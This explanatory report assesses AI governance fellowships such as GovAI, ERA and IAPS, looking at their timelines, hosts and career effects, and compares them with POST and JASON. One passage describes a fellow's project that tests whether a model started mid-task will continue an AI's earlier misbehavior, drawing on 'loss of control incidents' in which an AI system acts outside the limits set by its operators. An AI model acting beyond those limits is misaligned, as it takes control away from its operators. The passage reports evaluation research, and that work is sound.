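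Funders may know more than they have published. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results. He expects it did the same for its other large grantees, which could include some of the governance programs. In a review of its grants to careers programs, Coefficient Giving says applicants vary widely in how they monitor their outcomes, and it is considering whether to help set clearer standards.

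### The dispute over careers

The best argument that fellowships matter mainly through careers compares hours of work. A ten-week fellowship leaves roughly 310 hours for research, while five years in a full-time job come to about 9,200 hours, or 30 times as many. Even if a fellowship only helps someone start that job six months sooner, the field gains about 920 hours of work, three times what the fellow spent on research. Kidd makes a similar case for MATS, which he says mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety faster. A fellowship can also save employers some of the work of assessing candidates, even if it doesn't change who ends up in the field.

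Governments may also need people more than reports, because an agency with nobody who understands AI can't make much use of a good report. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in the 2025 annual report that the institutions that make decisions about AI, especially government bodies, are usually short of expertise and staff.

However, the career argument can make it almost impossible for a program to fail. If a report is good, the program takes credit for it. If the report is bad, the program can say the fellow was learning. If the fellow leaves the field, they take some understanding of AI with them. A program that counts all of these outcomes as successes has no reason to check whether its fellows' research is good.

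The argument was also stronger in 2020, when the field was small. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research programs in 2026. According to Żurek, the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Bringing in more junior researchers helps such a field less, at least until some of them become senior.

Some of the jobs fellows take might do harm. Clay estimated that about 30 of the people in his dataset worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Whether these jobs do good depends on what the people do there and on whether one thinks the companies should move faster, but a placement rate could include all of them as successes.

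Even if a fellowship's main product is a more capable researcher, the research still needs to be judged, because a fellow's report is some of the best evidence of what they can do. Experienced readers could compare each fellow's proposal with the finished report, without knowing who wrote them, and would learn more about the fellow's progress than from a job title.

A fellow can take a relevant job without influencing what happens there. Alexander Davies studied how neural networks generalize as a fellow at Cambridge in 2022, and ERA now lists him at the UK AI Security Institute. To credit the fellowship with influence there, someone would have to identify a decision that went differently because the institute hired Davies instead of the next candidate, and show that he wouldn't have been there without the fellowship.

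## Program designs that bring research closer to a decision

A report can affect a decision only if someone involved reads it before the decision is made. Programs can make this more likely by changing when they recruit, who sets the research question, where fellows work and how long funding lasts. All of these changes have drawbacks, and there is little evidence about which work.

### Forty weeks from application to report

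Applications for GovAI's summer 2027 fellowships close on 22 November 2026. Fellows start their research 28 weeks later, on 7 June, and finish on 27 August, about 40 weeks after the deadline. ERA's winter 2027 round is faster, ending on 26 March, 28 weeks after applications closed on 13 September.

Many policy processes are too quick for a 40-week schedule. The final version of the EU's code of practice came out only about eight months after the first draft. On GovAI's current calendar, someone who applied a week after the first draft would have started the fellowship about a month before the final version. American agencies often give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so a comment period that opens in December closes months before the summer fellows start.

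The delay matters less when fellows choose their topics late. After the two weeks that GovAI allows for exploring, a summer 2027 fellow on the Research Track could take up something that happened in mid-June and still have about ten weeks to work on it. But GovAI will have already chosen the cohort by then, so if governments start negotiating over AI chips that month, there may be no one in the office who knows the subject.

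Slow processes are a better match. The US Commerce Department's rule on cloud customers was still unfinished in 2026, five years after the first order, so 40 weeks would have made little difference. Officials and companies also need help after a rule is in place. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a project by Prakriti Bandhan on the EU code, a year after the final version came out. Under the code, companies are expected to have criteria for acceptable risks, and she was writing guidance on what those criteria should be. Yvette Bourcicot, the former Army official among IAPS's alumni, helped implement US state AI safety laws.

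Another project in ERA's 2026 cohort drew on events from around the same time. Cath Ge-Wang, an undergraduate in mathematics, worked on tests for AI models, using lessons from "recent loss of control incidents", in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set. Judging by the project's title, the tests start a model partway through a task in which an AI has already begun to misbehave, and check whether the model continues the misbehavior. Her collaborators, Rob Kirk and Alex Souly, work at the UK AI Security Institute, so people in a government body could use her results without waiting for a paper.

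ERA lists Ge-Wang's project as technical safety, and a technical fellow can start building a test without waiting for a legislature to act. Two governance fellows had related topics. Bella Willhite asked who should know when AI agents fail, and Anastasia Gnatenko worked on how British public services could report AI incidents. ERA doesn't mention a government partner for either. It also doesn't say which incidents Ge-Wang studied, when she chose the topic or whether the institute adopted her tests. Her project is evidence that fellows can respond to recent events, but it doesn't show that the response had any effect.

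### Letting a partner supply the question

An organization that proposes a project presumably has a use for the result. This is the main attraction of GovAI's Applied Track, which is for projects other than research. When GovAI advertised the summer 2026 round in *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows were to choose their own projects. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* says instead that GovAI or a partner pitches the projects. It adds that partners, including the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Far.AI and a research group at the Oxford Martin School, had already submitted some for summer 2026.

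Few of these partners make policy. GovAI names only one government body, the institute, and its summer 2027 page lists two funders, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, among the partners. Many of the past projects on GovAI's list, such as a brand strategy for an AI safety organization or software for an organization's internal work, are also not closely tied to any decision.

One past project was a series of memos "to inform live policy development". A fellow is unlikely to get closer to a decision than that, but GovAI doesn't say who received the memos or what came of them. The memos also can't be credited to partner-supplied questions, because GovAI was already listing them when fellows still chose their own projects.

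GovAI sends applicants who want to do policy research to the Research Track, where they pick their own topics. So the fellows most likely to write a report on what a government should do are the ones without a partner waiting for it. GovAI could let the AI Security Institute or a ministry pitch research questions as well. But the partner might offer only questions it considers too minor for its own staff, or lose interest before the fellow finishes.

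As a compromise, IAPS places fellows in a supervisor's existing work. On its research track, the fellow and supervisor define the question together in the first weeks. The supervisor can refuse the match, so at least one experienced person is more likely to want the answer. But that person is usually at a think tank and still has to get the report to an official.

### Working inside a participating organization

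Two IAPS fellows got close to the drafting of the EU code because their host organization, The Future Society, was taking part in it. Bourcicot worked with the same host. Such a host already knows the officials and the timetable, which a newcomer would need weeks to learn.

Britain's Economic and Social Research Council tried a longer and more expensive version from 2021 to 2023, funding 25 academics to spend 6 to 12 months in a government department as part of fellowships of up to 18 months. The fellowships cost just over £2.5 million in total, or about £100,000 each. For *Understanding the dynamics of research–policy fellowships*, Flinders and Benson-Egglenton (2025) interviewed 18 of the fellows and 11 people from the departments to find out what had gone wrong.

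Some departments and fellows hadn't agreed on what the job was. One fellow spent the placement building connections between officials and researchers, and thought the line manager was disappointed not to get a report. Another fellow's manager changed twice in the first few months, and almost nothing happened in the first month, which would be about a third of a twelve-week program.

Placing fellows in a ministry also did not guarantee them access to policymakers. Several fellows sat with government analysts, who often work separately from the people who write policy, and one took a while to realize that these were different groups. A fellow who went straight to the policy teams caused friction with the analysts. Several fellows worried that their work would go unused, and one host said that somebody had to keep reminding the political teams of a fellow's findings.

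Flinders and Benson-Egglenton were looking for problems, so their article doesn't show how often such placements succeed. UKRI, the public funding body that includes the council, has published a more favorable evaluation of the 2023 round. The evaluators thought the scheme was particularly good at building relationships and changing how people understood an issue, but saw room for improvement in its longer-term impact. These benefits are closer to the gradual influence Carol Weiss described than to a change in the wording of a law.

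An AI governance program has no time for the three-month settling-in period that the British scheme allowed, since a whole GovAI fellowship lasts three months. It can avoid some of the delay by agreeing with the host on a named manager, a substitute in case that person leaves, and the product the host expects.

### Starting in Washington

IAPS's fellows begin with a stay in Washington, where they meet their supervisors, work on their project plans and attend roundtables and policy briefings. A fellow who learns at one of these events that an agency has already rejected an idea still has time to change the research question, which would not be the case in week ten.

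The visit takes up two of the twelve weeks, although fellows would spend part of that time planning anyway. It is also less useful to a fellow whose likely reader is in Brussels or London. IAPS helps pay for travel and accommodation.

The evidence that a two-week stay helps fellows build contacts with officials is indirect. The 2022 joint survey suggests that a short stay can be worthwhile, but it measured contacts among participants, not with officials. IAPS likewise reports that fellows based in Washington especially value their relationships with other fellows. A better test would be to count how many fellows later sent a draft to an official they had met during the two weeks.

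### Paying fellows to finish

IAPS's extensions last up to 12 weeks. ERA offers its top fellows full-time funded positions of six months or more through its Research Scholars programme.

Extra time would have helped with the three ERA papers from 2025 that came out after the program ended. Jacob Schaal's paper on automation appeared about seven weeks later, so an IAPS extension could have covered the wait. Jake Charnock's paper on outside access to AI models took five months, so only a longer position like ERA's would have covered it.

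Money spent on extensions can't fund places for new fellows. If ERA paid scholars its current stipend of £1,000 a week, a six-month extension would cost £26,000, more than the stipends of two new fellows. Whether this is worth it depends partly on how many extended projects end in a finished report, and neither program gives that number. Even if ERA did, its figure would be hard to compare with other fellows' results, because ERA offers extensions only to its strongest fellows.

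A report finished later can also come too late for the decision. A program could instead reserve one week's pay per fellow for when a consultation opens or an official asks for a revision. At IAPS's basic rate, this would cost $1,500 per fellow, or $67,500 for a full cohort of 45. Some fellows would be too busy in their new jobs to do the extra week.

### Fellowships in the British Parliament

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) takes doctoral students for 13 weeks at 36 hours a week, a total of 468 hours, slightly fewer than in a twelve-week AI fellowship. Students typically write a POSTnote, a short, peer-reviewed briefing that members of both houses read to learn about new research.

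POST assigns fellows their topics, often in a field that is entirely new to them. They interview researchers, officials and companies, read the literature, revise the draft note with a supervisor, and help promote it when it comes out. Defining the topic still takes time. In an account on the website of a British doctoral training center (AAPS CDT, 2024), one student got an initial title from POST and spent the first week working out what the report should cover.

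Some fellows work for a parliamentary committee. In *Lessons from a POST Fellowship* (2025), Charlie Le Marquand, a doctoral student at York, describes working as a specialist for the Environmental Audit Committee from January to April 2025. Committees question ministers and publish recommendations, so a fellow working for one may be closer to a decision than a fellow writing a briefing. UKRI runs a similar three-month scheme with a range of policy organizations for about 125 doctoral students a year. It expects each student to write a briefing paper, take part in an inquiry or organize an event.

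The documented effects are mostly on careers. In *Understanding the outcomes and impacts from PhD policy fellowship schemes*, Parry (2021) found that several former fellows had reached positions of significant policy influence and that many ended up working in Parliament. Devyani Gajjar, for example, wrote about assisted dying as a fellow in 2022 and now advises POST on physical sciences and digital technology (Nuffield Foundation, *Devyani Gajjar*). Parry also credits fellows with improving the culture of Parliament, but in her summary she doesn't name a vote or law that a fellow's briefing changed. POST hosted her review, so it isn't fully independent.

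Such a law would be hard to find even if there were one. A POSTnote sets out the evidence impartially, and members on opposite sides of a debate can use the same note, so there may be no distinctive recommendation to look for in the final decision. But AI governance programs could copy the way POST has studied its readers. Between 2014 and 2017, the office used surveys, interviews and case studies to examine how members and their staff use research, including POST's own.

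### The JASON summer studies

JASON is a group of 30 to 40 mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes how they work. They meet in California for six weeks each summer, half the length of a GovAI fellowship, to answer questions from five to ten government agencies. They accept only specific, answerable questions and stay out of policy. An agency might ask whether a sensor can distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake, but not whether to sign a test ban.

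The effects Finkbeiner reports for JASON's advice are much more specific than any known effect of an AI governance fellow's report. The Pentagon ended a program to build an electric gun for the army after JASON advised that nobody could make it small enough for a tank. In 1995 the group concluded that experts could judge whether nuclear weapons were reliable without exploding them. Finkbeiner says this conclusion allowed the Clinton administration to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and that another study helped defeat the George W. Bush administration's plan for a new warhead.

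The gun is the most convincing case because the agency had a yes-or-no decision to make and followed the advice, whereas many other things affect whether a president signs a treaty. Finkbeiner wrote a book about JASON and isn't a member, but she doesn't quote any official saying that a study decided one of these matters. Agencies would discuss the group's influence with her only in general terms, and JASON doesn't formally track what happens to its studies. Her examples therefore fall short of the third level of evidence, testimony from an independent participant.

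Congress sometimes goes further and forbids new money for a nuclear weapons program until JASON has reviewed it, so officials can't make the decision without the report.

| | POST doctoral fellowship | JASON summer study | AI governance fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Who sets the question | POST | A government agency, in discussion with JASON | Usually the fellow or supervisor |
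| Who is expecting the answer | Members of Parliament | The agency | Often nobody in government |
| Who does the work | A doctoral student, often new to the topic | Senior scientists, half of them members for more than 14 years | Often someone early in their career |
| Security clearance | Basic checks and a counter-terrorism check | Top secret | Not normally part of the program |
| What the report offers | A balanced account of the evidence | A technical finding | Often a policy recommendation |

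POST's doctoral students are no more senior than many AI governance fellows, and JASON's scientists have less time. Most importantly, AI fellows usually lack a reader who has asked for the answer. They also lack a track record with that reader. Members of Parliament know what a POSTnote is, whoever wrote it, but an official who receives a fellow's report has to decide whether to trust a stranger. Institutes such as GovAI could help by building long relationships with particular offices and sending them fellows' work in a standard form.

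Security checks would be harder to copy, but not impossible. POST says clearance usually takes 6 to 12 weeks. GovAI planned to tell winter 2027 applicants its decision in October, so a fellow could often be cleared before starting in January. But POST accepts only people who have lived in Britain for three of the previous five years, while GovAI recruits worldwide.

JASON's approach would suit technical questions in AI governance better than most policy questions. For example, Joshua Obayomi's 2026 project at ERA is about whether reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by rewarding good results, lowers the cost of spreading training across many sites. If it does, governments may find it harder to verify who is training powerful models. A clear answer could help an agency plan these checks, and an independent expert could review the calculations.

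### The price of closeness

Researchers who work for a particular reader have fewer questions to choose from. In 2011 JASON's incoming head, Gerald Joyce, planned to tell agencies that the group couldn't usefully do the social-science studies they sometimes requested. Much of AI governance is social science. A fellow who wants to ask whether a government is pursuing the right goal would fit badly in either POST or JASON, and research on strategy questions is already hard to finish in a summer.

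A research group also finds it harder to stay independent when its readers fund it. Around 2001, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told JASON to accept three new members of the agency's choosing. Finkbeiner reports that JASON refused and lost the source of nearly half its budget, until another Pentagon office agreed to fund it. In 2011, she thought the group's position seemed secure. In 2019, the Pentagon dropped plans for a new contract two days before the old one expired, and an official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists didn't know why. Physics World reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, then gave the group a short-term contract.

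JASON survived because its members were eminent and had other salaries, and because several agencies wanted their work. A fellow on a three-month stipend who hopes for a job with the host has much more reason to soften an unwelcome finding.

Closeness to a decision can also keep research from the public. Half to three-quarters of JASON's studies are secret, and even unclassified ones can be hard to get. Congress ordered a study of how the plutonium in nuclear weapons ages. The unclassified summary, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is dated 25 March and marked as restricted to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its contractors. An unredacted copy came out in August. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) accuses the agency of trying to withhold the study and says the findings cast doubt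 on its case for urgently making new bomb cores. The Union campaigns on this issue, but the restriction is printed on the summary.

Losing the right to publish would hurt a new researcher more than an established one. One academic in the British government scheme had nothing to publish after 18 months and feared it would look like a pause in their career. Another, whose contract had no clause protecting the right to publish, told Flinders and Benson-Egglenton about spending a lot of time explaining to the department why publishing was necessary. Some academics also abruptly lost access to their data and email when their time in the scheme ended, with no plan for finishing the work.

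A fellowship program has more bargaining power than a fellow, so it could refuse to place anyone until the host agrees in writing to what the fellow may publish and by what date. When the full report has to stay private, the agreement could require at least a short public summary.
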